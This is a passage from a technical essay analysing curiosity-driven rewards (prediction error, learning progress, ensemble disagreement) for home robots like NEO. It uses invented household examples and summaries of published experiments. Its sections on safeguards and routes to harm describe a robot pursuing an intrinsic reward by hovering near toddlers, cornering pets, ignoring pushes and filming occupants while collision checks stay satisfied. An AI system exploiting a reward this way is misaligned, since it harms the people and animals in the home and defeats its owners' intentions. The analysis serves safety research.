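Contact can add another source of prediction error. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's hands have tactile sensing and force control. A touch sensor's reading barely changes until something presses on it, so while the robot stands across the room, its model can predict the reading almost perfectly. If the hand rests on a toddler's arm, the reading changes every time the toddler pulls, and the robot can't see the muscles that cause the change.

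This matters only if the designers have the world model predict touch. The agents built by Burda and colleagues and by Pathak and colleagues predicted features of images. A robot built the same way would gain from touching someone only through what its camera saw next. The case for approaching is therefore stronger than the case for touching, and both depend on the designers' choice of sensors and encoders.

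### What would hold the robot back

The total reward, r_task + β·r_int, contains no term for distance from a person. Walker and colleagues' model penalizes the robot for time but not for closeness. If a parent pushes the robot away, the reward doesn't fall unless a designer has built in a penalty. The push may even raise the reward, because it is another event the world model didn't predict.

A robot's controller can still block actions that the reward favours. In Zhang and colleagues' system, for example, a separate checker screens the code for unsafe patterns before the robot runs it. A collision check could likewise stop a robot's hand before it hits a child. But the same check would let the robot hover half a metre away all afternoon, because hovering causes no collision.

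Safeguards can also fail. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule against spilling a drink on anyone may leave out the dog, or that the robot may act on an outdated observation. The paper discusses 30 trials of a safety system on a four-legged robot. The remaining failures occurred because the system misunderstood the situation or put a boundary in the wrong place, not because it failed to enforce a correct boundary.

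1X lists a soft body, covered joints and low-inertia drives among NEO's safety features. These should make contact less harmful, but they don't make it less frequent. The list doesn't mention children or pets.

Makers of simpler robots do give safety advice about children and pets, but they leave it to the owner to manage the risk. In its manual for a robot vacuum cleaner, Philips (2021) tells owners to keep pets, hair and body parts away from the machine and to supervise children. The *Safety Warning* for the temi mobile robot also says to keep pets away. SwitchBot's *Safety Information* asks owners to supervise both children and pets while the robot is running. Owners can follow this advice by putting the dog in another room, but it would be much harder to follow if the robot went looking for the dog.

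### Routes to harm

None of the sources cited so far describes a home robot that hurt a person or an animal through curiosity. Tsai and colleagues discuss physical harm from household robots, but their home scenarios are thought experiments about a robot called Tony. The lack of a case isn't very reassuring, since the robots now reaching homes don't seem to have a curiosity reward. Because the sources contain no such case, the dangers below are inferences from how robots, people and animals move, not from injury statistics.

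Toddlers are probably most at risk because they fall so often. Adolph and colleagues measured 17 falls an hour, so a robot that stayed beside a child for 15 minutes of play would be there for about four. A child might hit the robot on the way down or grab it for support. The robot could also fall. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, two or three times as much as a typical toddler, and SMARTmania reports that it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher in the press trial.

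Some of NEO's published figures are relevant to this danger. Its control network makes about five decisions per second, according to Humanoid Guide. 1X gives the robot's walking speed as 1.4 metres per second, so it covers about 28 centimetres between decisions, although faster low-level controls may stop it sooner. 1X also gives a value below 250 for the head injury criterion, a measure of how violently an impact accelerates the head, but doesn't state the impact speed or whether the figure applies to a child's head.

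Children also reach for things that come near them. The maker of temi warns people to keep fingers and hair away from moving parts, but a toddler can't follow such a warning. 1X says NEO's covered joints make its surface pinch-proof, which should help protect fingers but not prevent injuries from a fall.

For a frail adult, the main danger is probably tripping. A robot that follows closely may be in the way when the person steps back or turns round, and one that waits in a doorway may make someone with a walking frame steer around it. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* mentions a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots that support older people. The review found benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about usability and safety. These robots were there to help, so we can't use the findings to estimate how often a curious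 robot would trip someone.

A robot that breaks off a task may also be carrying something. Tsai and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot arm holding water stopped in 0.73 seconds without allowing for the liquid's movement. The water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid into account, the arm needed 0.87 seconds to stop, but the water tilted only 5.3 degrees. If a curious robot carrying a cup of hot tea turned towards a toddler, even an emergency stop could spill the tea and scald the child.

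A cat can usually walk away from a robot, but not if the robot is blocking the only door. A cornered cat may scratch or bite, and it might hurt the next person who picks it up. Repeated approaches might also keep a timid animal away from its food or litter tray. It's hard to guess how stressful this would be, and it surely varies between a nervous cat and a dog that treats the robot as a toy. Someone would have to observe real animals with such a robot to find out.

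A robot that seeks out prediction errors about people reduces the privacy of everyone in the home, because it will keep its camera on them and record more of them than a robot that looks only where its chores require. 1X promises to blur people in the images that its remote operators see, but SMARTmania notes that this doesn't hide the rest of the home, including letters on a table. Blurring the operator's view also wouldn't stop the robot from following someone around, because the world model could still use the original images. Keeping those images on the robot would limit the loss of privacy, but many people would still dislike having a camera follow them from room to room.

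### How people judge a robot that strays from its task

In videos by Walker and colleagues, Kuri, a small wheeled robot with a movable head, checked boxes in a classroom while its user sat at a laptop without looking at it. The robot did not follow or touch anyone. The researchers staged detours like those in their reward model. In three online surveys, 264 people watched the videos and rated the robot on five-point scales after each one.

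In the first survey, 72 people rated the robot's competence at 4.30 on average when it checked only the requested box. The average was lower when it also checked another box: 3.67 if it checked a nearby box afterwards, 3.46 if that extra box was further away, and 3.60 if it checked the extra box first. People rated the robot as more curious after each kind of detour, but also as more intrusive and less likeable. Some also trusted it less. One participant wasn't sure whether the robot had reported the contents of the right box or the last one it had looked into.

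The second survey, also with 72 people, tested whether a useful detour would make the robot seem more competent. When the extra box was the one the user needed next, the robot scored 3.79, compared with 3.56 for an ordinary detour and 4.27 for none. In another video, the robot inspected a trashcan, but only 13 people mentioned it in their descriptions, so we can't learn much about odd targets from their ratings.

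Explanations helped a little in the third survey, which had 120 participants. The robot scored 3.42 for competence when it made a detour and said nothing, 3.53 when it reported what it had found in the extra box, 3.58 when it added that it had been curious, and 3.76 when it instead added that it had thought the information would be useful. It scored 4.36 when it made no detour, so the best explanation recovered about a third of the loss.

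These ratings may understate how much a curious robot would bother people at home. The participants were watching someone else's robot look into boxes, and a detour to a baby's cot would presumably seem more intrusive. Some people might enjoy the attention, though.

Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues found some support for this in *Human perception of intrinsically motivated autonomy in human-robot interaction* (2022). They put a small ball-shaped robot on a round table with a low foam wall and let 24 people nudge it with a wand for about five minutes in each of two conditions. The robot kept adapting its behaviour to an intrinsic reward in one condition, while in the other it reacted to its sensors but had stopped learning.

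Participants rated the adapting robot about 0.8 points higher for warmth on a seven-point scale and liked it more. Competence ratings hardly differed, perhaps because the robot had no task it could neglect. The estimated difference in discomfort was small, but with so few participants, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 points lower to 1.25 points higher for the adapting robot. The study therefore doesn't rule out that this robot made people noticeably more uncomfortable. The adapting robot could also reverse and wobble, while the other only rolled forward, which may account for some of the difference in warmth.

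The robot had no camera and sensed only its own motion, so it couldn't have singled out a person across a room. Its reward was also different from prediction-error curiosity. It was based on predictive information, which measures how much the last sensor reading S_{t−1} reveals about the next one, S_t:

I(S_t; S_{t−1}) = H(S_t) − H(S_t | S_{t−1})

H stands for entropy, so the first term is large when the readings vary a lot. The second is the randomness that remains once the robot knows the last reading. For pure static the two terms are equal, and the reward is zero. Scheunemann and colleagues used an approximation of this formula, and they acknowledge that its assumptions don't strictly hold once people start to interact with the robot. Still, the reward is meant to favour behaviour that is both varied and predictable. Even with a perfect model, prediction-error curiosity rewards the randomness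 that this formula subtracts. The people with the wands never interacted with a robot that used that kind of curiosity.

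## Rewarding learning progress instead of error

The ball-shaped robot's reward used a formula from information theory to subtract randomness. A learning-progress reward removes it by comparing an older and a newer version of the robot's world model. Both versions predict the same event, and the reward is the older version's error minus the newer version's. If a month of watching static has made the newer version no better at predicting static, the robot gets no reward for watching more of it. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement, but it has proved difficult to measure reliably.

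### Why the noise cancels

Write the outcome again as y = m + ε, where m is the true average and ε is noise with variance σ². If the older version predicts f_old and the newer one predicts f_new, the reward for one experience is

(y − f_old)² − (y − f_new)²

= (m − f_old)² − (m − f_new)² + 2ε(f_new − f_old)

Both squared errors contain ε², so it cancels no matter how large the noise is. The last term averages to zero as long as neither version has trained on this particular outcome. So on average, the reward equals the drop in reducible error.

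Training cut the expected error for the black-or-white point on the television screen from 0.41 to 0.25, so the reward is 0.16. After that, both versions predict 0.5 and the reward is zero.

The total reward for progress is also limited. If the robot always compares its model with the version just before it, the rewards add up to the first error minus the last. In the invented household, the toddler's error starts at 12 and cannot fall below 4, so the robot can earn at most 8 points from the child. In the earlier comparison between hovering and a 20-minute chore worth one point, hovering earned more reward once β exceeded about 0.0002. With this form of progress, if β is below 0.125 and the toddler doesn't change, one chore earns more than everything the robot could ever learn about the toddler.

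### Comparing like with like

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) warn in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that rewarding a robot for prediction error can lead to dangerous behaviour. The robot might run fast into a wall again and again because it can't predict how it will bounce.

A crude measure of progress can also reward a robot that learns nothing. Suppose the robot compares its error now with its error a few seconds ago. When it looks at television static, its error is high, and when it closes its eyes, the error drops to almost nothing. This measure counts the drop as progress, so the robot can collect reward by repeatedly opening and closing its eyes in front of the television. It could do the same by glancing back and forth between a toddler and a blank wall.

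Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity avoids this by comparing errors only within similar situations. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) describes a version in which the robot stores every experience as a set of sensor readings, an action and the readings that followed. To predict what an action will do, the robot finds the most similar stored experience and assumes the same result.

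At first, all experiences belong to one region. When a region holds more than 50 of them, the algorithm splits it in two, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. A home robot might end up with one region for pushing the chair and another for beeping at the cat, without anyone labelling either.

Each region keeps a list of its own prediction errors, from which the robot calculates

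progress = average error in an earlier window − average error in the latest window

The windows count only experiences in that region, so time the robot spends elsewhere doesn't affect them. To choose an action, the robot lists some candidates, finds the region each belongs to and picks the candidate whose region shows the most progress. About one time in five it acts at random instead, so it can return to regions it has neglected.

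### A robot dog on a playmat

Oudeyer and colleagues tested the method on AIBO, Sony's robot dog. They put it on a baby's playmat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. It could turn its head, swing a leg and crouch to bite, and it set the angle or strength of each movement. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether a toy was in view, something was in the robot's mouth or something was swinging in front of it. Each action took about a second.

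In the run described in detail, the robot began with random movements. It then mostly looked around, learning mainly that there was nothing to see in most directions. Next it began biting and bashing, but seldom while facing a toy. Later it often looked at the toys without matching its actions to them. In the last phase, it tried to bite the toy it could bite and bash the one it could bash. During some stretches, it did this 30 times as often as a robot that chose its actions at random.

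Other runs were similar, though the phases sometimes came in a different order. Nobody had programmed the order or rewarded the robot for a successful bite, so the experiment is good evidence that learning progress can lead a real robot from easy activities to harder ones. It is weaker evidence that learning progress keeps a robot from fixating on static, because the playmat had no television and the researchers compared their robot only with random action, not with a robot rewarded for error. They report, however, that the same method kept a simulated robot from getting stuck on noise.

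Later versions added a second robot, which Kaplan and Oudeyer's *Intrinsically motivated machines* describes as a preprogrammed "adult" that could answer the learner's sounds. Oudeyer and Smith's *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process* (2016) reports that the adult imitated the learner whenever the learner made a sound while looking at it. The learner typically explored the toys first before moving on to calling to the adult. Before the learner had worked out which action suited which object, it also called to a toy elephant and tried to bash the adult, which was out of reach.

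If the adult had been a toddler, the calling would have been mild probing, and the bashing would have been worse if the child had been within reach. The same reward produced both behaviors, because it contained nothing about what the robot was hitting. The adult followed a simple rule, so the robot could eventually learn to predict its replies. Kaplan and Oudeyer call such opportunities "progress niches" and note that they disappear as the robot's predictions improve. A toddler's replies are less regular and would probably take much longer to learn.

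### How old the older model should be

With a neural network, the robot can save an earlier version of its world model and test both versions on the same experience. The simplest form is δ-progress, which uses the version from δ updates ago:

r = L(θ_{k−δ}) − L(θ_k)

Here θ_k stands for the network's weights after k updates, and L is the error on the experience.

If the lag is too short, the two versions are almost identical and the reward is close to zero even when the robot is steadily learning. Kim and colleagues used a lag of one update, and in seven of their eight tests the agent showed no clearer preference for animate agents than an agent that turned at random. They could not lengthen the lag much because the method has to store every version in between, and storing more than three took too much memory.

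A lag that is too long rewards the robot for things it learned long ago. In the invented household, the chair's error falls from 1 to 0.001 over ten visits. Comparing the current model with the one from before the first visit still gives a reward of 0.999, although there is almost nothing left to learn. Each improvement also adds to the reward on every visit until the older model includes it. With a lag of δ visits, the 8 points available from the toddler become 8δ, so the designer has to reduce β to match.

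Kim and colleagues solved the memory problem with γ-Progress, which keeps only one older model and moves it slightly towards the newer one after each update:

θ_old ← γ·θ_old + (1 − γ)·θ_new

They set γ to 0.9995, so each update moves the older model's weights 0.05% of the way toward the newer model's. The older model is then a running average of past models whose average age is about 2,000 updates. If the newer model stopped changing, the gap between their weights would shrink to 37% after 2,000 updates and to less than 1% after 10,000. The reward therefore fades slowly. With this lag, the curious agents paid a lot of attention to animate agents before losing interest in those they had learned to predict.

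### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

A robot can also keep prediction error as its reward and subtract the part it will never be able to remove. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, gave the world model two outputs for each number it predicts: the expected value f and a variance v, which estimates the noise. The reward is

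r = (y − f)² − η·v

averaged over all the numbers in the observation, with η setting how much of the predicted noise to subtract. If η is 1 and v equals σ², the expected reward is (m − f)², the reducible error.

The difficulty is getting v right. The training minimises

(y − f)² / 2v + (λ/2)·log v

A large v shrinks the first term but raises the second, so the model can't minimize the loss just by treating everything as noise. With λ at 1, however, the average loss is lowest when v = (m − f)² + σ², which is the whole current error, including the part that more training would remove. If the variance output learns faster than the main prediction, it can cancel the reward for something the robot has yet to learn. The robot might then treat a toddler as noise and leave early. It would hover near the child less, but its world model would be worse at predicting where the child will step.

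Mavor-Parker and colleagues first tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits. An identical image followed each 0, and a random digit from 2 to 9 followed each 1. A model rewarded for plain error kept receiving much more reward for the random pairs, while the new method learned to reward both kinds of pair equally. They then put agents in simulated buildings with four or six rooms, where an action could set off a noisy television. Both kinds of curious agent explored about equally well without the television, but only the agent that subtracted noise explored much of the building when the television was present.

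### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues combine the two ideas in Learning Progress Monitoring. Their robot doesn't store an old world model. A second network, the error model g, learns how large the previous version's error usually was for a given observation x_t and action a_t. The reward is

r = g(x_t, a_t) − log(current error)

where g estimates the logarithm of the previous version's mean squared error. Both networks update after a fixed number of steps, and the reward stays at zero until the robot has collected enough errors to train the error model.

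The error model provides an average because a single old prediction may be right by luck. A poor model that always predicts a white point on the screen will be right half the time. If the robot compared its better model with one of those lucky guesses, the reward would be negative even though the robot had learned something. Hou and colleagues prove a link between their averaged reward and the information the model has gained, but they assume that noise is of the same kind and size everywhere, which isn't true in a home with a still chair and a restless cat.

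In the digit test, the new method's rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps and treated the two kinds differently until then.

The next test was a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 positions. In one version, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,340 positions in that version, more than agents using any other method. They also visited the most positions, 1,434, when one wall showed random pixels, but visited slightly fewer than agents using another method in the maze without noise.

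A third test gives clearer evidence that the method may explore less than others when there is no noise. The agent controlled a simulated car in a valley, and the researchers divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 combinations. Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 76.5% of them, fifth among seven methods. When an extra action produced random readings, it covered 67.0%, the highest average. Curiosity with the encoder of Pathak and colleagues fell from 90.9% to 12.8%, a drop that surely isn't due to chance, and noise subtraction fell from 33.0% to 13.2%. The second-best method in the noisy version reached 61.0%. Learning Progress Monitoring's lead over it could be chance, because each figure comes from only five runs and the results for Learning Progress Monitoring varied widely.

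### Curiosity-Critic

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) starts with the robot's progress on everything it has experienced so far. One could measure this progress after each update by adding up how far the error has fallen on all past experiences. When these sums are added over a whole training run, most terms cancel, because the error after one update is also the error before the next. The total for each experience is its error when it happened minus its error at the end of training.

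The robot can't know the final error in advance, so another network, the critic, estimates it:

r = current error − critic's estimate of the lasting error

At each step, the robot measures its prediction error and trains the world model on the outcome. The critic then trains on the remaining error. Estimating how hard something is to predict should be easier than predicting it, so the critic can settle well before the world model does.

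Bhaskara and Wang tested this on a 30-by-30 grid of cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black and white points, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The table gives averages from five runs of 35,000 steps.

| Reward | Final error in the learnable half | Time spent there late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
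| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

One-step progress did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang blame the noise in a measurement based on a single outcome, and they point out that random movement does well on a grid without walls. The algebra suggests another reason. In their version of one-step progress, the newer model has already trained on the outcome used to test it. Suppose the older model correctly predicts m for a random point, and the update moves its prediction a fraction α of the way towards the latest outcome. The average reward is then

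α(2 − α)σ²

When α is 0.1, this equals 0.19σ², so the robot keeps earning reward for fitting the latest burst of static. Testing both models on an outcome that neither has trained on would remove this reward.

The critic also succeeded because the noise was unusually easy to handle. Once the model predicts 0.5 for every random point, its error is exactly 0.5 at each one, whether the point is black or white. The total error is therefore the same at every visit, and the critic came within 5% of it after only 400 steps. Every cell was also either completely learnable or completely random, whereas a toddler's behavior is partly learnable and partly random.

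### The household with a progress reward

The robot in the invented household now goes wherever the next visit will reduce its error most, and it stops when no visit would reduce the error by at least 0.01. With the television on, the robot first visits the washing machine twice, then the toddler five times in a row. It makes 62 visits in all, 42 of them to the toddler.

If noise subtraction or the critic worked perfectly, it would reward all the error that the robot could still remove, rather than the part it removes in one visit. Learning Progress Monitoring uses logarithms, so it rewards the proportion by which the error falls. This table shows how many visits each thing receives before its reward drops below 0.01.

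| Thing | Fall in error | Removable error | Fall in the logarithm of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Static | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Washing machine | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Toddler | 42 | 64 | 28 |
| Toddler's share of all visits | 68% | 74% | 51% |

The last column assumes that the chair has a small lasting error of 0.01, as it would with a real camera. Otherwise the error would keep halving, and the robot would earn the same reward from the chair forever.

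With all three rewards, static stops attracting the robot in the long run, but at least half of the robot's visits are to the toddler. The logarithm reduces the toddler's share because the error that can't be removed makes each improvement proportionally smaller.

The toddler gets so many visits because the robot learns about the child slowly. Each visit removes a tenth of the learnable error for the child, compared with half for the other things. If it removed half for the child too, the robot would stop after 9 visits to the child under the plain progress reward, even though the child would still have the most to teach it. Changing the cutoff has much less effect on the toddler's share of visits, which stays at about two-thirds. Lowering the cutoff to 0.001 gives the toddler 64 of 93 visits, and raising it to 0.1 gives 20 of 31.

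The prediction-error robot also visited the toddler 42 times in a row with the television off, but the matching number is a coincidence. That robot soon returned to the child permanently, while the progress robot is free to do something else.

### When the toddler changes

This freedom lasts only while the toddler behaves the same way. If the child starts to run and the error goes back to 12, the robot has another 8 points to learn and makes another 42 visits. Even if the error rises only to 6, which leaves a quarter as much to learn, the robot still makes 29 visits, because its progress shrinks by just a tenth each time.

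Hou and colleagues saw a similar revival in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The intrinsic reward faded as the agent learned the rooms it could reach, then jumped after about 20 million steps, when it entered a new area. Similarly, a toddler who learns to run gives a home robot something new to learn, but the robot doesn't have to go anywhere to find it.

How soon the robot's interest returns depends on the method. Under Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, the robot would at first avoid the child after the change, because its latest errors would be larger than its earlier ones, making the measured progress negative. It would then rely on its random actions to come back. A method that tests two versions of the model on the same experience avoids this problem, because both versions predict the child's new behaviour poorly. The reward becomes positive as soon as the newer version begins to adapt.

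The robot's own forgetting could have the same effect. Bhaskara and Wang note that a world model can get worse at things it has already learned as exploration continues. After a week of folding laundry, the robot might predict the cat less well than before, and relearning the cat's habits would count as progress.

### When noise looks like progress

The noise in a progress reward cancels on average, but the robot has to act on a limited number of experiences. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity is especially sensitive to this noise because its two windows contain different experiences, each with its own random errors. If something produces a single number with bell-shaped noise of variance 9, and each window holds 25 experiences, the difference between the windows' average squared errors has a standard deviation of 3.6, even when the robot is learning nothing. In the household, the robot's true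 progress in predicting the toddler from the first 25 visits to the next 25 is only about 2.8, so it could easily mistake noise for learning progress.

A screen of static is less misleading than this single number because the errors at thousands of independent points average out within each image. Errors in predicting a toddler don't average out in the same way. If the child turns towards a parent when the model expected a step towards a ball, the prediction is wrong at every point the child covers. So a robot rewarded for progress may judge its progress more accurately with the television than with the toddler, and could leave the child too early or stay because of progress that isn't real.

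Some implementations add a bias. Bhaskara and Wang replaced negative rewards with zero, arguing that they come only from noisy estimates. But negative errors cancel out the positive ones on average. If true progress is zero and the estimate has bell-shaped noise with standard deviation s, setting negative values to zero leaves an average reward of about 0.4s. This probably did little harm on their grid, where the random cells produced steady errors, but it could give a robot a lasting reward for watching an erratic cat.

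Longer windows make the estimate more reliable, but the robot has to spend more time with the toddler to find out whether it still has anything to learn from the child. With 100 experiences in each window, the standard deviation in the example falls from 3.6 to 1.8, and the robot needs 200 experiences with the toddler before it can make its first full comparison.

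## Rewarding disagreement among several predictors

A learning-progress reward compares errors, and every error contains noise. A reward called ensemble disagreement deals with this noise by leaving the outcome out of the reward. The robot trains several world models and gets a reward when their predictions differ, because at least some of the models must then be wrong and more training should help. It gets no reward when the predictions match, however inaccurate they turn out to be.

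### How the reward works

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, took the idea from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label next. One method trains a committee of models and picks the examples they disagree on most. The curious agents trained five world models at once. Each model started from different random weights and trained on its own random sample of the agent's experiences, with some experiences appearing twice and others not at all.

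For a given observation and action, let f_i be the prediction of model i, and f̄ the average prediction of all k models. The reward is the variance:

V = (1/k)·Σ(f_i − f̄)²

Suppose five untrained models predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the lamp on the washing machine, which gives a reward of 0.08. After training, all five predict 1 and the reward is zero. The models might start with the same spread for the black-or-white point of static, but each learns to predict the average, 0.5. They agree, so the reward is again zero, although each model still has an average squared error of 0.25.

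If the noise bears no relation to the models' predictions, the average error of the ensemble splits into three parts:

average of E[(y − f_i)²] = V + (m − f̄)² + σ²

Prediction-error curiosity rewards all three terms, while disagreement rewards only V. Disagreement leaves out the irreducible part, σ², so the robot no longer has a reason to watch static forever. But it also leaves out the middle term, the error that the models have in common, some of which may be reducible. If all five models predicted 0.4 for the lamp, the robot would have a lot to learn about it but would get no reward for learning it. Different starting weights make such a coincidence unlikely early in training.

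Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta also tried rewarding the variance of the models' errors, which did much worse in Atari games. If one model predicts 0.3, another predicts 0.7 and the outcome is 0.5, their errors are the same size even though the models disagree.

### Tests with noise

This paper introduced the digit test that Mavor-Parker and colleagues and Hou and colleagues later used. In that test, disagreement fell to almost zero for both the predictable and the random pairs, while prediction error kept giving a higher reward for the random ones.

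Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta then tested agents in a copy of the maze where Burda and colleagues had put a television. Agents given either reward learned about equally well without the television, but those rewarded for disagreement did better with it. The researchers also added noise to the controls in a set of Atari games, so that at each step the game was equally likely to repeat the previous action or carry out the new one. Agents rewarded for disagreement again did better than those using the older methods, though they started more slowly in Pong.

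These results come from learning curves, but Hou and colleagues give figures for an ensemble in their test with the simulated car. It had the highest coverage of the seven methods without noise, 91.2%, and the second highest with noise, 61.0%. The drop in coverage shows that an ensemble isn't immune to noise while it is learning. The noisy action also froze the car, so part of the drop may be due to time the car lost.

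### A robot arm that learned to touch things

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta also tested disagreement on a real Sawyer arm with seven joints. Three objects lay on a table, and a fixed depth camera recorded the scene. For each action, the policy chose one of 224 × 224 points on the table, one of 16 angles, and whether to grasp or push. This gave it about 1.6 million possible actions, most of which would touch nothing. The arm got a reward only for choosing actions whose results the five models predicted differently, not for touching an object.

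A practical advantage of rewarding disagreement is that the robot can calculate the reward before it acts, because disagreement depends only on the current image, the action and the models. The training algorithm can therefore calculate how a small change in the action would change the reward and adjust the policy directly. Prediction error depends on what happens after the action, so a robot rewarded for it has to act first and learn by trial and error.

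The arm learned to interact with the objects in fewer than 1,000 tries. The researchers tested the policy it had learned after 700 interactions, using 80 actions on objects it had never seen. The arm touched an object in about 67% of those actions, compared with 17% under a random policy and 1% under a policy trained on prediction error.

The last figure isn't a fair comparison of the two rewards, because the prediction-error policy was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning rather than direct adjustment. In a simulation with a single object, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta found that direct adjustment was about ten times faster than reinforcement learning, so the training method probably explains much of the gap on the real arm. The comparison with random action is more useful. The experiment had no television or other deliberate source of noise, so it doesn't test whether rewarding disagreement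 keeps a real robot from being distracted by static.

The experiment shows that a real robot can learn to reach for things and touch them without any reward for touching. The objects moved when the arm pushed them, and the models' predictions of how they would move still differed. The same would have been true of a cat's tail on the table, and the reward doesn't distinguish a tail from a toy.

### Planning towards places the robot hasn't been

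A robot rewarded for prediction error discovers that a place is surprising only after going there. By the time its policy has learned to return, its world model has already trained on what it saw. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent designed to look ahead instead.

Its world model compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how this state will change over a series of actions. The agent can start from a remembered moment and imagine a sequence of future states without producing any images. At each imagined step, five small networks predict features of the next image, and the variance of their predictions is the reward. The policy trains on these sequences to find actions that lead to high disagreement later. The agent then acts in the real environment, adds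 what it sees to its data and trains everything again.

A home robot using this method could head from the hall to the playroom because its models disagree about what a toddler there will do next, without first having to meet the child by chance and receive a reward. If its world model kept track of people it couldn't see, it might also follow a child who had left the room.

Sekar and colleagues link disagreement to expected information gain, which measures how much the next observation should teach the robot about the right weights for its model. If h stands for the features of the next image and w for those weights, then

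information gain = H(h) − H(h | w)

The first term is the robot's total uncertainty about the image. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the weights, which comes from noise. Disagreement approximates the difference between the two terms when every model assumes noise of the same fixed size.

Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed body walk or run. The agent saw only images of 64 by 64 pixels. After it had explored without any task reward, the researchers gave it a task, and it trained a new policy entirely inside its world model. On most tasks this policy almost matched that of an agent that had received the task reward all along. A version that planned only one step ahead did worse. The main experiments didn't include a noisy television.

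Researchers still build on this method. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses disagreement in the latent state to train a world model for self-driving cars before adding any task reward. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in Plan2Explore, which scores each imagined step separately. A plan can therefore spend all of its 15 or so steps at one uncertain junction in a maze and collect the full reward at every step.

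Their method, Conditional Information Gain, subtracts the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same plan already account for. For the second step of a plan, the reward is

r₂ = log(K₂₂ + s − K₁₂² / (K₁₁ + s))

K₁₁ and K₂₂ are the disagreements at the first and second steps, K₁₂ measures how much the models differ in the same way at both steps, and s is an estimate of the noise. If K₁₁ and K₂₂ are 1 and s is 0.1, the value inside the logarithm is 1.1 when the two disagreements are unrelated (K₁₂ = 0) and 0.19 when they are identical (K₁₂ = 1).

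Joseph and colleagues compared seven methods on twelve simulated tasks, five of which had noise that the agent's actions affected. In three noisy grid worlds, only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore kept solving the tasks. The performance of the other methods, including random network distillation and the 2017 encoder method, dropped to nearly zero. The paper describes both successful methods as immune to this noise by construction. But in a noisy maze with a simulated four-legged robot, Plan2Explore explored less than it had without noise, while Conditional Information Gain kept nearly all of its coverage.

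In a home, the newer reward would discourage the robot from planning to watch a toddler make the same movement 15 times. It would do less to stop the robot from returning to the toddler later, because the subtraction starts over with each plan. A toddler who did something different at every step might also keep producing disagreements that earlier steps didn't account for.

### How long a toddler stays interesting

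How soon the robot loses interest depends on how much data the models need before they agree. Suppose each model learns a single average from its own independent sample of n outcomes, y₁ to y_n, with variance σ². Its prediction is the average of its sample, so the models' predictions vary by about

V ≈ Var((y₁ + … + y_n)/n) = nσ²/n² = σ²/n

The robot doesn't have to collect separate data for each model, because random samples drawn with replacement from one shared set of n outcomes give about the same result.

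In the invented household, the lowest possible error was 9 for the static and 4 for the toddler. This example assumes that both numbers are pure noise and that the robot loses interest when V falls to 0.01. For the static, the robot has only one average to learn, which takes 9/0.01 = 900 observations. An average for the toddler takes only 4/0.01 = 400, but the toddler behaves differently near a ball than near a parent. If there are 100 such situations, each with its own average, the robot needs 400 observations in each.

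| Source | Noise variance | Situations | Observations until V = 0.01 | Total reward by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 9 | 1 | 900 | about 66 |
| Toddler | 4 | 100 | 40,000 | about 2,600 |

At one observation per second, the static would hold the robot's interest for 15 minutes and the toddler for about 11 hours. The ensemble is working correctly the whole time. The toddler is less noisy than the static, and the models' predictions will eventually agree for both, but agreement takes longer for the toddler because there is much more to learn.

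The example assumes that the robot learns nothing about one situation from another, but neural networks usually generalise between similar situations. If the 100 situations amounted to only 10, the robot would need 4,000 observations of the toddler, still more than four times as many as of the static. Rare situations, however, take longer to learn. If the child wakes from a nap once a day, the robot needs more than a year to collect 400 observations of waking.

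The last column of the table shows another difference from learning progress. One-step progress rewards each improvement only once, so the robot could earn at most 8 points from the toddler. Disagreement rewards the remaining uncertainty at every visit, so the total from one situation is about σ²(ln n + 0.58), which grows slowly but without limit. A designer would therefore need a much smaller β to keep the reward from watching the toddler from competing with the reward for chores.

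One might suspect that the toddler wins only because the reward handles noise badly. In fact, a better correction for noise makes the toddler's lead larger. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, an ideal learner's bonus for exploring an option never rises with the noise in its observations, because noisier observations are less useful. Disagreement ignores this and measures only how uncertain the models are now. For a single average with bell-shaped noise, the information gained from one more observation is

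½·ln(1 + V/σ²) = ½·ln(1 + 1/n)

The variance σ² cancels out, so by this measure the static and any one toddler situation become boring after the same number of observations. With 100 situations, the toddler would hold the robot's interest 100 times as long as the static, up from 44 times.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that information gain does fade to zero as data accumulates. They assume that the environment follows a fixed rule, that the noise is the same size everywhere and that the model can learn the rule. For one type of model, they also show that it fades at a rate of

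n^(−1/(2 + D/α))

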